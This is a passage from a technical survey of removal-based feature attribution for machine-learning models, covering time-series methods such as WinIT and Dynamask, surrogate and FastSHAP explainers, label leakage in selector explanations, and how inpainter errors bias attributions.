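WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time) removes a whole stretch of readings instead. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, define $i(a,b)$ as the change in the prediction at time $b$ when a generator replaces one sensor's readings from $a$ to $b$. They measure the change by adding up the absolute differences in the probabilities of all outcomes. The effect of the reading at time $a$ on the prediction at time $b$ is then

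$$I(a,b) = i(a,b) - i(a+1,b), \qquad I(b,b) = i(b,b).$$

Suppose a spike at hour 5 raises the predicted probability at hour 7 from 0.1 to 0.9. Replacing hours 5 to 7 changes the two outcome probabilities by 0.8 each, so $i(5,7) = 1.6$. Replacing only hours 6 and 7 changes nothing, so the reading at hour 5 gets a score of 1.6. Replacing hours 4 to 7 has no further effect, so the reading at hour 4 scores zero. For one prediction, the scores in a window add up to the effect of replacing the whole window. WinIT then averages the effects of a reading at time $a$ on the predictions at $a$ and the following steps, up to the window length $N$.

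This procedure credits the moment when information arrived, which may not be the moment the model uses. For example, a model might use only a patient's current temperature, which jumps at noon and is still high at 2 pm. If we remove the 2 pm reading, or both the 1 pm and 2 pm readings, the generator fills in high values based on the earlier readings, and the output hardly changes. The output falls only when we also remove the noon reading, so that reading gets the credit for the 2 pm prediction even though the model no longer uses it. As with other leave-one-out scores, a sensor that the model never uses still gets zero.

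WinIT's generator conditions on all sensors' readings before time $a$, but not on the other sensors' readings from $a$ to $b$, although these stay in the input. If systolic and diastolic blood pressure fall sharply together and only the systolic readings are replaced, the generator may put a normal systolic value next to a very low diastolic one. It also draws each step independently given the past, so a generated series can fluctuate more from step to step than a real one.

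The table compares WinIT with FIT, marginal replacement and Dynamask, a mask-based method described in the next subsection. Delayed Spike is a new version of Spike in which the label changes two steps after the spike. The first three columns give the AUPRC, and the last two give the fall in AUROC for predicting death in MIMIC-III.

| Method | Spike | Delayed Spike | State | Top 5% removed | Top 50 per patient removed |
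|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.260 | 0.098 | 0.099 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.230 | 0.066 | 0.073 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.278 | 0.068 | 0.082 |
| Marginal replacement | 0.944 | 0.005 | 0.027 | 0.049 | 0.066 |

Dynamask gives many readings the same score, so its narrow lead on State depends on how the calculation treats ties. With a stricter calculation, Dynamask's result falls to 0.038, while WinIT's stays at 0.26.

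Most of WinIT's advantage over FIT seems to come from the window. On Delayed Spike, WinIT's results improved sharply until the window covered three steps, the two-step delay plus the current step. The measure of change mattered little. In a more conservative version of the hospital test, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of absolute differences reduced the AUROC drop only from 0.078 to 0.076. These experiments didn't vary the generator, so they don't show how much WinIT depends on realistic replacement values.

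### Learned masks and learned replacements

The main alternative searches for a mask, as some of the image methods do. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, introduced Dynamask, which gives each reading a weight $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1 and blends it with a replacement:

$$\tilde x_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\, x_{t,i} + (1 - m_{t,i})\, \mu_{t,i}.$$

In one version of Dynamask, the replacement value $\mu_{t,i}$ is the sensor's average over nearby steps, either past steps only or both past and future ones. Dynamask then optimizes for the smallest set of readings that preserves the prediction. It doesn't need a generator, but the average includes the reading it is supposed to replace, so some of the original information remains.

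Crabbé and van der Schaar also changed the State test by counting the relevant sensor as important at every step, not just when the state changes. They measured precision (the share of highlighted readings that are important) and recall (the share of important readings that are highlighted), averaged over cut-offs. Dynamask had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.70, compared with 0.44 and 0.60 for FIT. Integrated gradients had an AUPRC of 0.79, up from 0.041 in the original test. Part of that rise is automatic, because a third of all readings now count as important. FIT also loses points under the new definition because it gives low scores to readings that confirm an unchanged prediction.

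Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, replaces the fixed average with a neural network $g_\theta$ and trains it together with the mask:

$$\min_{m,\theta}\; \lambda_1 \lVert m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert g_\theta(x) \rVert_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(\tilde x)\big).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the prediction changes. The network could in principle replace one of several regular spikes with a similar spike, where an average would flatten it, but the objective has no term that favours realistic values. Because the network processes the complete series, it can also copy the readings it should replace. The penalty $\lambda_2$ discourages this by pulling the network's output towards zero. When Enguehard lowered $\lambda_2$ from 1 to 0.1, recall fell from 0.75 to 0.08.

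On State, the method's precision was 0.885 and its recall 0.781, well above FIT's 0.421 and 0.549. On MIMIC-III, however, replacing readings with zero, which was each measurement's overall average in the standardized data, did almost as well as using the network. One test measured how much the predictions changed when the top readings were removed, with higher scores meaning a larger change. Dynamask scored 0.097, a learned mask with zeros 0.116 and the best network 0.122, so about three quarters of the gain over Dynamask came without learned replacements. The best network used only past readings, and one that also used future readings scored 0.118.

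In *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing values with zeros or means changes the shape of a series, while blurred or learned values can stay close enough to the original to reveal the answer. Their method, ContraLSP, trains replacements to resemble series from a dissimilar group. A replacement may therefore look realistic, but it is designed to contrast with the original rather than to be typical given the kept readings.

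On State, ContraLSP had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.81, compared with 0.45 and 0.59 for FIT. The contrastive training contributed little, since the scores were still 0.88 and 0.80 without it. Removing the part that smooths the mask over time lowered precision to 0.77, so the mask seems to matter more than the replacement values here too.

Neither Enguehard nor Liu and colleagues included WinIT in these comparisons. The benchmark results are also hard to reproduce. Dynamask's original paper reported a precision of 0.88 on State, but Enguehard reported 0.71 and Liu and colleagues reported 0.36. FIT's precision stayed between 0.42 and 0.45. Enguehard attributes differences from the original results to errors in Dynamask's code.

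### Where generative replacement still works

Generative replacement is still a reasonable choice for regularly sampled data with delayed effects, but it no longer performs best in most comparisons. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes masking-based methods as dominant in the field. *TimeSAE* (2026) still uses WinIT as a baseline but leaves out FIT because WinIT performs better.

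*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports results on four synthetic datasets and one of ECG recordings. WinIT had a higher AUPRC than Dynamask on three of the five, but TimeX, which trains a surrogate, scored higher than both on all five. On the ECG data, TimeX scored 0.472, Dynamask 0.328 and WinIT 0.305. On the synthetic LowVar dataset, TimeX scored 0.867, Dynamask 0.139 and WinIT 0.167. WinIT may be at a disadvantage because these tasks involve classifying a complete series, and Leung and colleagues designed it for models that update their predictions at every step.

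Irregular records are harder to handle. A patient's history may contain a blood test on Monday and a prescription on Thursday, with nothing in between, but the usual generators for FIT and WinIT require a value at every time step. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) adapts both methods to clinical events by marking the removed events as unobserved instead of generating values for them, and this version performed best. A model that already accepts missing events doesn't need a generator to fill them in, and using one adds a source of error.

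Even on regularly sampled data, FIT's scores can be hard to interpret. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) reports that they jumped abruptly between five-minute steps in intensive-care data, and suggests that the cause is FIT's step-by-step use of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. However, the scores can reasonably change abruptly even when the measurements change smoothly, because a score for new information should fall when no new information arrives.

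A small linear test in *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) suggests that FIT and WinIT can miss direct effects. The second of two readings was a multiple of the first plus noise. Both methods gave the first reading a score of zero, whether the model used only the second reading or both. Dynamask gave it only 0.01 when the model used both. FIT's zeros follow from its design, because the prediction came after the second reading. WinIT's zeros are more surprising. With a window of two steps, its formula should on average credit the first reading even when the model does not use it, because that reading helps the generator predict the second. The zeros may therefore reflect the test's settings, such as a window of only one step.

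## Surrogate models that predict from partial inputs

An infiller has to predict every missing feature, including those the model ignores, but an explainer only needs the model's average output. A surrogate learns to predict that average directly. Its training repeats four steps:

1. Draw an input $x$ from the data.
2. Draw a coalition $S$ at random, without regard to $x$.
3. Hide the features outside $S$ and run the surrogate $g$ on the rest.
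4. Compare the result with $f(x)$, the original model's output on the complete input, and adjust $g$ to reduce the difference.

The original model runs only on real inputs, and the training needs no labels.

### Why the surrogate learns the conditional average

Many complete inputs share the same kept values, and $g$ gives them all the same output, so it can't match $f(x)$ every time. The loss determines which output is best. Frye and colleagues use squared error, for which the best output is the conditional average $v(S)$, as the derivation of the samplers' score showed.

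For classifiers, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' class probabilities. It differs from cross-entropy only by an amount that does not depend on $g$, so both losses have the same minimum. Let $v$ be the average of $f(X)$ over all inputs that share the kept values $x_S$. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

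$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(X)\,\|\,g) \mid X_S = x_S\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(X)\,\|\,v) \mid X_S = x_S\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(v\,\|\,g).$$

The first part is the same for every surrogate. The second is zero only when $g = v$.

In the earlier example of a model that outputs $x_1$, the target for a surrogate that receives only $x_2 = 1$ is 1 in 90 percent of cases and 0 in the rest. Squared error and cross-entropy are both lowest when the surrogate predicts 0.9, the correct conditional value. Absolute error is lowest at 1, the median, so it is the wrong loss for this purpose.

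The random draw in step 2 matters as much as the loss. If the mask depended on the input, the surrogate would learn the average output given both the kept values and the choice of mask. For example, if training hid $x_1$ only when it was 0, the surrogate would learn to output 0 whenever $x_1$ was missing, whatever the value of $x_2$. The gaps in hospital records mentioned earlier cause the same problem.

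### Marking missing features

The surrogate also needs a way to distinguish a hidden feature from a measured one. Frye and colleagues replace hidden features with −1, a value that never occurs in their data. This would fail in a standardized column, where −1 is an ordinary value one standard deviation below the mean. The placeholder can instead be a value outside the column's range, or the network can take a second vector of zeros and ones that marks which features are present, in which case the placeholder value no longer matters.

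Vision transformers allow a neater solution. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) set the attention scores of hidden patches to a large negative number in every layer. The network exponentiates these scores to get weights, so the hidden patches get a weight of practically zero and pass no information to the others.

A transformer trained only on complete images may not predict sensibly when patches are hidden this way. Covert and colleagues therefore fine-tune a copy of the original classifier on randomly masked images. They report that this training is important for handling partial inputs properly.

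### Which masks to train on

The distribution of masks used in training doesn't change the optimal surrogate as long as every coalition can occur, because $v(S)$ is the best output for each coalition separately. But an actual network has to handle all coalitions with limited capacity and training time, so it will be most accurate on the kinds of masks that appear most often in training.

Flipping a fair coin for each feature gives every coalition the same probability, but when there are many features, almost all coalitions contain about half of them. With 196 image patches, more than 99 percent of such masks keep between 77 and 119 patches. The surrogate would be trained on almost no nearly empty or nearly complete images, which count heavily in a Shapley value.

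Covert and colleagues instead draw the number of patches to keep uniformly and then choose that many at random, so about 10 percent of the masks keep fewer than 20 patches. *FastSHAP* draws masks with the Kernel SHAP weights, which favour masks that keep very few or nearly all patches even more. With 196 patches, about 31 percent of these masks keep fewer than 20, and 17 percent keep or hide exactly one.

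Leave-one-out scores require only the complete input and inputs with one feature missing, so a surrogate for computing them could train on those masks alone. But the output changes little when one feature is missing, so even a small error in the surrogate could be larger than the score.

### How surrogates compare with generators

Frye and colleagues compared a surrogate with their autoencoder and with marginal removal on the drug survey, abalone, census and MNIST handwritten-digit datasets. The table uses the same mean squared error measure as the comparison of samplers, and lower is better.

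| Dataset | Marginal removal | Autoencoder | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| MNIST | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The best possible score for the drug survey is 0.0436. Subtracting it from each method's score gives an estimation error of 0.0198 for marginal removal, 0.0100 for the autoencoder and 0.0005 for the surrogate. The autoencoder's error is about half that of marginal removal, and the surrogate's is less than 3 percent of it. The best possible score is unknown for the other datasets, but on MNIST the surrogate's total score was less than half of the autoencoder's.

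The surrogate has an advantage because it is trained to minimize this score. The comparison is still fair, since the score is lowest at the true conditional value. The autoencoder has a harder task because it must model all the pixels of a digit, including details that don't affect the classifier. In the later study by Olsen and colleagues, the separate regressions had a smaller lead over the best samplers.

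The surrogate's scores also varied less across ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0001 or 0.0002, compared with 0.0005 to 0.0009 for the autoencoder. The surrogate needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations to estimate Shapley values with the same precision, because it gives the average in one evaluation, while the autoencoder's estimates include sampling noise.

However, a surrogate serves only one model, like the separate regressions for tables, and retraining that model requires a new surrogate. A surrogate outputs only a number, such as 0.7, rather than completed images of digits that a user could inspect, so users can't tell from the output whether it is wrong. Attributions computed with a surrogate, like other conditional Shapley values, can also give credit to features the model never uses.

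### Training a second network to output attributions

A surrogate can evaluate each coalition with little compute, but a Shapley value still requires many such evaluations. FastSHAP trains another network, the explainer, to output all the attributions for an input in one run.

Its training loss is the weighted least-squares problem that Kernel SHAP solves separately for each prediction. Let $v_x(S)$ be the surrogate's output for one class and $\phi_\theta(x)$ the explainer's attributions for that class. Training minimizes

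$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \sum_{j \in S}\phi_{\theta,j}(x)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where the probability of drawing $S$ is proportional to its Kernel SHAP weight. If the attributions also add up to $v_x(N) - v_x(\varnothing)$, the exact Shapley values minimize this loss. The explainer therefore never needs examples of correct attributions, which would be very expensive to compute.

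FastSHAP can make its attributions add up to the required total by dividing any discrepancy equally among the features. If two attributions add up to 0.46 but should add up to 0.50, each increases by 0.02. Jethani and colleagues also reduce noise in training by pairing each coalition with its complement, the set of features it leaves out.

On tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations to roughly match the accuracy of one run of the FastSHAP explainer, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. Both comparisons treat Shapley values calculated from the surrogate as the ground truth, so they measure the explainer's error but not the surrogate's. In a separate test, FastSHAP was similarly efficient with marginal removal and with a fixed baseline, so its speed does not depend on the surrogate.

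The image experiments used ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Jethani and colleagues divided each image into 196 squares and ran versions of the deletion and insertion tests. These versions measure how often a separate evaluation model still agrees with the original classifier. The deletion test gives an exclusion score, where lower is better, and the insertion test gives an inclusion score, where higher is better.

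| Method | CIFAR-10 exclusion | CIFAR-10 inclusion | Imagenette exclusion | Imagenette inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, zero baseline | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Kernel SHAP, surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| FastSHAP, surrogate | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| GradCAM (gradient-based) | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The first two rows use the same explanation method but remove squares in different ways, and the surrogate improves all four scores. Some of this gain may come from the evaluation model, which learned to handle missing squares in much the same way as the surrogate. The evaluation model also trained on masks that kept or removed each square by a coin flip, so the parts of the curves where nearly all squares are present or missing rely on masks that were very rare in its training.

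FastSHAP and Kernel SHAP with the surrogate estimate the same Shapley values, but FastSHAP does better on exclusion and worse on inclusion. Kernel SHAP ran with default settings and its maps were very noisy, so it had probably not converged. Covert and colleagues found that it needs more than 100,000 samples per prediction to converge for a vision transformer. Without the exact values, it is hard to tell which method's estimates are closer to them.

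After 146 minutes of training, FastSHAP explained 1,000 Imagenette images in about 2.4 seconds, while Kernel SHAP with the surrogate took almost ten hours. If a surrogate is already available, FastSHAP takes less total time than Kernel SHAP, including training, beyond about 250 images on Imagenette and about 1,500 on CIFAR-10, where training took longer.

ViT Shapley, the method of Covert and colleagues, applies the same idea to vision transformers. Its explainer is another transformer, which they fine-tune from an existing model because training from scratch works less well. They also prove a limit on its average error. For $n$ patches,

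$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \phi_\theta(x) - \phi(x) \rVert_2\big] \le \sqrt{2H_{n-1}\,(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)},$$

where $H_{n-1} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the explainer's loss and $\mathcal{L}^*$ the loss of the exact Shapley values. The bound justifies training without correct examples, but it is not an error estimate that a user can simply read off. $\mathcal{L}^*$ is usually unknown, and it is above zero whenever patches interact. With 196 patches, an excess loss of 0.01 still allows an error of 0.34, the combined length of all 196 deviations. The exact values in the formula are also those of the surrogate, so any mistake in the surrogate remains.

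Covert and colleagues report that ViT Shapley gave the best overall results among the attention-based, gradient-based and removal-based methods they tested on photographs of objects and pets and on X-rays of bones and joints.

### Answers hidden in the mask

Some fast explainers output a set of features instead of scores. A selector network chooses a few features of each input, and a predictor network predicts the label from those features alone. If the two networks train together, the selector can encode the label for the predictor in its choice of features.

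Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, demonstrate this on MNIST with L2X, a method of this kind. L2X selected a single pixel from each image, and its predictor identified 96.0 percent of the digits. One pixel can't show which digit was written, but its position can serve as a code, such as one corner for a 3 and another for a 7. A choice among 784 pixels can carry up to 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3. Jethani and colleagues prove that when the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, selecting at most one feature is enough for perfect prediction.

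They fix this by training the predictor on random masks, as with a surrogate, but with the true labels as targets. Because the training masks are independent of the input, the predictor has no code to learn. EVAL-X uses such a predictor to test other explanations, and REAL-X uses one as part of a new selection method. The table shows the accuracy of each method's own predictor on MNIST and the accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selected pixels. INVASE is another existing method, and BASE-X is a control that optimizes like REAL-X but trains both networks together.

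| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's result is close to guessing. The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most informative because it suggests the improvement comes from separate training rather than a better optimizer. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next-best method had 2.29.

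Joint training can also cause a method to omit a feature that determines which other features matter. In three simulated datasets, the sign of one feature determined which of two formulas produced the label. REAL-X selected this feature every time, while the other methods selected it in 24 to 62 percent of cases. They could leave it out because their choice of the remaining features already revealed its sign. However, REAL-X selected more irrelevant features, which made up as much as 10.7 percent of its selections, compared with at most 3.1 percent for INVASE and BASE-X.

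Later work shows that a predictor trained on random masks does not detect every explanation that encodes the predicted label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations built from only the predicted label and statistics on how strongly each word is associated with each label. With ten words from each film review, these explanations reached an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7 percent. The words are typical of the label, so EVAL-X can predict the label from them even if they had nothing to do with the model's prediction.

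Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem precisely. An explanation encodes the label if knowing that the selector chose these features helps predict the label even after one knows their values. Formally, let $E_S$ be 1 if the selector chooses $S$ and 0 otherwise. The explanation encodes if $y$ and $E_S$ are dependent given $x_S$ for some selections that occur with positive probability.

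Their example has three independent binary features $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label equals $a$ in 90 percent of cases when $c = 1$, and equals $b$ in 90 percent of cases when $c = 0$. A selector shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, but never shows $c$. The label then matches the displayed value 90 percent of the time. Someone who knew only that $a = 1$, and not why the selector chose to show $a$, would expect a match 70 percent of the time. The two rates differ because the selector uses $c$ to choose which feature to show, without showing $c$ itself.

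If an explanation may show only one feature, EVAL-X scores this selector higher than alternatives that do not encode. Its average log-likelihood is −0.64 bits, compared with −0.88 for always showing $a$ and −1 for always showing $c$. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score does not encode, but this guarantee does not apply when a limit on explanation size makes that score unattainable.

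Their alternative score, STRIPE-X, builds on a measure of how much information the selection adds about the label once the displayed values are known. In the example, the selection adds 0.15 bits for the selector and zero for an explanation that always shows the same feature. They prove that STRIPE-X ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one, and use it to find encoding in language models' explanations of film-review sentiment. In practice, the extra information must be estimated with a model, which could again be wrong.

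Ordinary attribution scores can have a milder form of the problem. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) point out in *Don't be fooled* that SHAP and LIME explain one chosen class, so their highest scores go to features that support it. Suppose a patient has a 55 percent risk of readmission and a discharge note that says "denies chest pain". If the explanation shows "chest pain" but leaves out "denies", the patient may appear to have an 80 percent risk. A perfect surrogate would not prevent this, because the error comes from showing only the top features, which hides the evidence against the class. Jethani and colleagues instead propose Shapley values for how closely the whole distribution over classes matches the prediction from all features, so that evidence for any class can count.

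### Checking whose behaviour the surrogate describes

When a surrogate is wrong, the attributions explain the surrogate's output instead of the original model's. The Shapley calculation never runs the original model, so the attributions add up to the difference between the surrogate's outputs with all features known and with none known. A surrogate with low average error can still be badly wrong for some inputs. Suppose a model has a rule that raises its output from 0.1 to 0.9 for one percent of patients, and the surrogate has not learned the rule. On complete inputs, this adds only 0.0064 to the mean squared error, which is easy to overlook beside an unavoidable variance of 0.04. But for those patients, the attributions would explain a prediction of 0.1 when the model gave 0.9.

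This failure is easy to detect because $v(N)$ should equal $f(x)$. A user can run the surrogate with nothing hidden and reject explanations for inputs where its output differs noticeably from the model's. With everything hidden, the surrogate's output should equal the model's average output. Replacing these two values with the exact ones makes the attributions sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output, but does not correct the surrogate's errors when only some features are hidden.

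One way to test a surrogate on partial inputs is to check whether it is right on average. Among held-out cases where it outputs about 0.7, the original model's outputs on the complete inputs should also average about 0.7. This check is best done separately for small, medium and large coalitions, since errors at one size could otherwise cancel those at another. But a surrogate that always gave the overall average would also pass, so passing is necessary but not sufficient. Another check is to draw completions from a generator for a few coalitions, run the original model on them and compare the average with the surrogate's output. A large disagreement means that the surrogate, the generator or both are wrong.

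With few features, one can train a separate model for every coalition. Jethani and colleagues did this to check EVAL-X on their three simulated datasets, which have 11 features and therefore 2,048 coalitions. They scored the features selected by four explanation methods with both EVAL-X and the separate models, using the AUROC. The EVAL-X scores were 0.011 to 0.027 lower on the first dataset and at most 0.005 lower on the other two. The best method was the same either way, but on the first dataset L2X scored slightly above INVASE with EVAL-X and below it with the separate models, although the paper says that the trend among the methods stayed the same. Even a small error can therefore change the order of methods with similar scores. The scores are also averages over many inputs, which can hide large errors on individual coalitions.

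EVAL-X and its 2,048 reference models learned from the true labels, so they estimate the probability of the outcome given the features. To check a surrogate, the separate models should instead learn from the original model's outputs. The two training targets lead to the same values only if the original model gives the correct probabilities.

Frye and colleagues found that retraining and conditional removal nearly agreed on the drug survey. They trained 1,024 random forests, one for each subset of the ten features, and calculated each feature's average contribution to accuracy. The results matched the conditional Shapley values of their original forest, averaged over the dataset. This suggests that the original forest had learned the data well. If it had ignored a useful feature with no proxies, only retraining would have given that feature credit.

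Another option is to train the original model on randomly masked inputs from the start, which Covert and colleagues also consider for vision transformers. The model can then predict from partial inputs itself, so the explanation no longer depends on a second model. This requires control over the model's training. The model's predictions from partial inputs may still differ from the true conditional averages, but they at least come from the model being explained.

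## How the infiller's errors enter the explanation

An infiller draws from an estimate $\hat p$ of the true conditional distribution $p$. However many fills the explainer averages, the result approaches the model's average output under $\hat p$, not under $p$. The remaining error is

$$\hat v(S) - v(S) = \int f(x_S, u)\,\big[\hat p(u \mid x_S) - p(u \mid x_S)\big]\,du,$$

where $u$ stands for the possible values of the removed features. The infiller's mistakes matter only where the model responds to them. If a classifier treats all grass alike, drawing the wrong kind of grass costs nothing, but any mistake that shifts the average output becomes an error in the attribution.

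### Why more samples don't help

Suppose a classifier outputs 0.9 when a picture contains a certain object and 0.1 when it doesn't. We remove the object and fill the hole. If the object would reappear in 2 percent of fills drawn from the true conditional distribution, the conditional value is $0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1 = 0.116$, and the object's leave-one-out score is $0.9 - 0.116 = 0.784$. An infiller that redraws the object in 60 percent of fills raises the average output to 0.58 and lowers the score to 0.32, although the classifier is the same.

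With $M$ independent fills, the expected squared error of the estimate is

$$\big(\hat v(S) - v(S)\big)^2 + \frac{\operatorname{Var}_{\hat p}(f)}{M}.$$

Using more fills reduces only the variance. In the example, the squared bias is 0.215 and the variance with a single fill is 0.154, so bias is the larger part of the error even then. With 1,000 fills, a 95 percent confidence interval for the score would run from about 0.30 to 0.34, well below the correct score of 0.784.

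If the output varies by at most $R$ across possible fills, the bias cannot exceed $R$ times the total variation distance between $\hat p$ and $p$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The example reaches this limit, since the gap between the two scores is $0.8 \times 0.58 = 0.464$.

In Shapley values, the error also spreads to other features. If the picture is divided into the object and its background, and the classifier's average output over all pictures is 0.2, the correct Shapley values are 0.742 for the object and −0.042 for the background. The faulty infiller changes them to 0.51 and 0.19, moving 0.232 of credit from the object to the background, even though the classifier ignores the background. Both pairs add up to 0.7 because the values for the complete and the empty input are still right.

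*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) calls conditional estimation "error-prone", but its analysis assumes exact conditional values, so its results don't cover errors in that estimation.

### Redrawing what was removed

Diffusion inpainters can fill a hole with something that matches its outline, sometimes the same object that the mask removed. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of this but no rates. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identifies other cues that can bring an object back, such as its shadow or similar objects nearby. *OSOR* (2026) adds that general inpainters are designed to complete a picture rather than to remove things from it, so their output depends on how well the mask covers an object's visible effects.

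These papers are about photo editing, where redrawing a removed object is always a failure. In attribution, whether it is a failure depends on the cue that led the infiller to redraw the object. If the kept pixels include the object's shadow, a correct conditional sample should usually restore the object, as with the leftover edges of the rose hips described earlier.

The outline of a mask can leak information about the removed pixels. When a segmentation network cuts out a bird, for example, the hole is bird-shaped, but the value $v(S)$ is supposed to depend only on the kept pixels. A rectangular mask avoids this leak but also removes some of the bird's surroundings.

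Yuan and colleagues trained their inpainter to give similar results when the mask is larger or has a different shape. On 300 images with a known background behind the object, its perceptual error was 0.084, compared with 0.092 for LaMa and 0.104 for an inpainting version of the newer Stable Diffusion XL. This error measures how close a fill is to one true background, so it does not show whether an infiller's samples vary as they should.

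Simpler replacements can also leave evidence behind, so returning to a fixed fill would not reliably solve the problem. When Agarwal and Nguyen completely blurred 2,000 photographs, the classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32.

### Inventing something else

An infiller can also add evidence for another class. Suppose a classifier gives a picture a 0.9 probability of "sheep" and ignores a patch of grass in the corner. If the infiller paints a dog there in 30 percent of fills, and the dog lowers the probability of "sheep" to 0.5, the grass scores 0.12 instead of zero. If the explanation were for the class "dog", the same fills would make the grass look like evidence against a dog.

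Wang and colleagues counted such insertions in 2,000 pictures of landscapes, interiors, buildings and other backgrounds, masking 20 to 80 percent of each picture. Both people and a vision-language model evaluated the results. Wang and colleagues propose a correction called ASUKA.

| Inpainter | Cases found by people | Cases found by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the prompt "background" | 274 | 675 |
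| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ASUKA | 87 | 136 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | 27 | 72 |
| FLUX.1 Fill with ASUKA | 5 | 50 |

By the human count, the rate fell from about 14 percent with Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 1.4 percent with FLUX, a newer model. The two kinds of judge rank the inpainters in the same order, but their counts of out-of-place objects differ by up to a factor of ten. These rates are averages over many scenes, and the rate for a particular hole may be much higher.

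ASUKA uses a second network that predicts the average content of the hole. The average is blurry but contains no surprising objects. In theory, the correction favours fills close to this average $m$:

$$\hat p_\lambda(u \mid x_S) \propto \hat p(u \mid x_S)\, e^{-\lambda\, d(u, m)^2},$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two fills and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. This is useful in photo editing, but it can bias an attribution. Even if $\hat p$ were exactly right, the correction would make uncommon content too rare. If the object in the first example truly belonged in 40 percent of fills, suppressing it altogether would raise its score from 0.48 to 0.8. An infiller with few unexpected objects is not necessarily one with the right distribution.

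Colour is a less obvious source of error. Many current inpainters work on a compressed version of the image, and decompressing it shifts the colours slightly. *Benchmarking Single-Step Inpainting Methods for Multi-Object 3D Gaussian Splatting Scenes* (2026) found that the diffusion inpainter PowerPaint produced higher-fidelity fills than LaMa but was more likely to invent content. Pasting the original pixels back outside the mask often left the filled area visible because its tone differed. An explainer has to paste these pixels back because the kept features must keep their values, so a classifier that is sensitive to edges may respond to the seam. In Wang and colleagues' test, FLUX is the newer model but had a larger mismatch along the mask's edge than LaMa (69 versus 46).

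Language models can introduce similar errors through stereotypes. Suppose a classifier's output for a sentence about a nurse is 0.8 with "he" and 0.4 with "she", and 70 percent of such sentences in the data use "she". The attribution for "he" is the output with "he" minus the average output over the fills, which should be 0.28. If the language model fills in "she" 90 percent of the time, the attribution rises to 0.36, and the classifier appears more sensitive to gender than it is. Kim and colleagues compared two versions of BERT and found that they gave the same words different attributions for the same classifier.

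### Masks unlike those in training

An inpainter may also fail because it never learned to fill holes of a certain kind. Agarwal and Nguyen tested this with DeepFill on 50 photographs of birds, using a segmentation network to outline each bird. The results were realistic when DeepFill replaced the bird, but when it kept the bird and replaced the background, as a search for sufficient evidence requires, it pasted feathers and beaks into the scenery.

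When the inpainter copies pieces of the kept region into the filled area, the copies give the classifier extra evidence for the bird. If the classifier recognizes the filled picture, the kept region may look sufficient partly because of these copies. Agarwal and Nguyen judged the fills by eye and did not measure how much the copies raised the class probability, but the copying is clearly visible in their examples.

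Newer inpainters also have problems. *Benchmarking Single-Step Inpainting Methods* reports that BrushNet, which was trained mainly to create new foreground objects, has difficulty producing a plain background. Wang and colleagues found that the first version of their model left visible marks along jagged mask edges, which appear when software shrinks a detailed mask with a smooth outline. They fixed this by adding jagged masks to the training data.

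Their training masks mixed object shapes, irregular strokes and a few rectangles, but LIME and Shapley values often remove many small, scattered patches. An inpainter that performs well on standard tests may therefore still do badly on the masks an explainer needs.

### Evidence from medical scans

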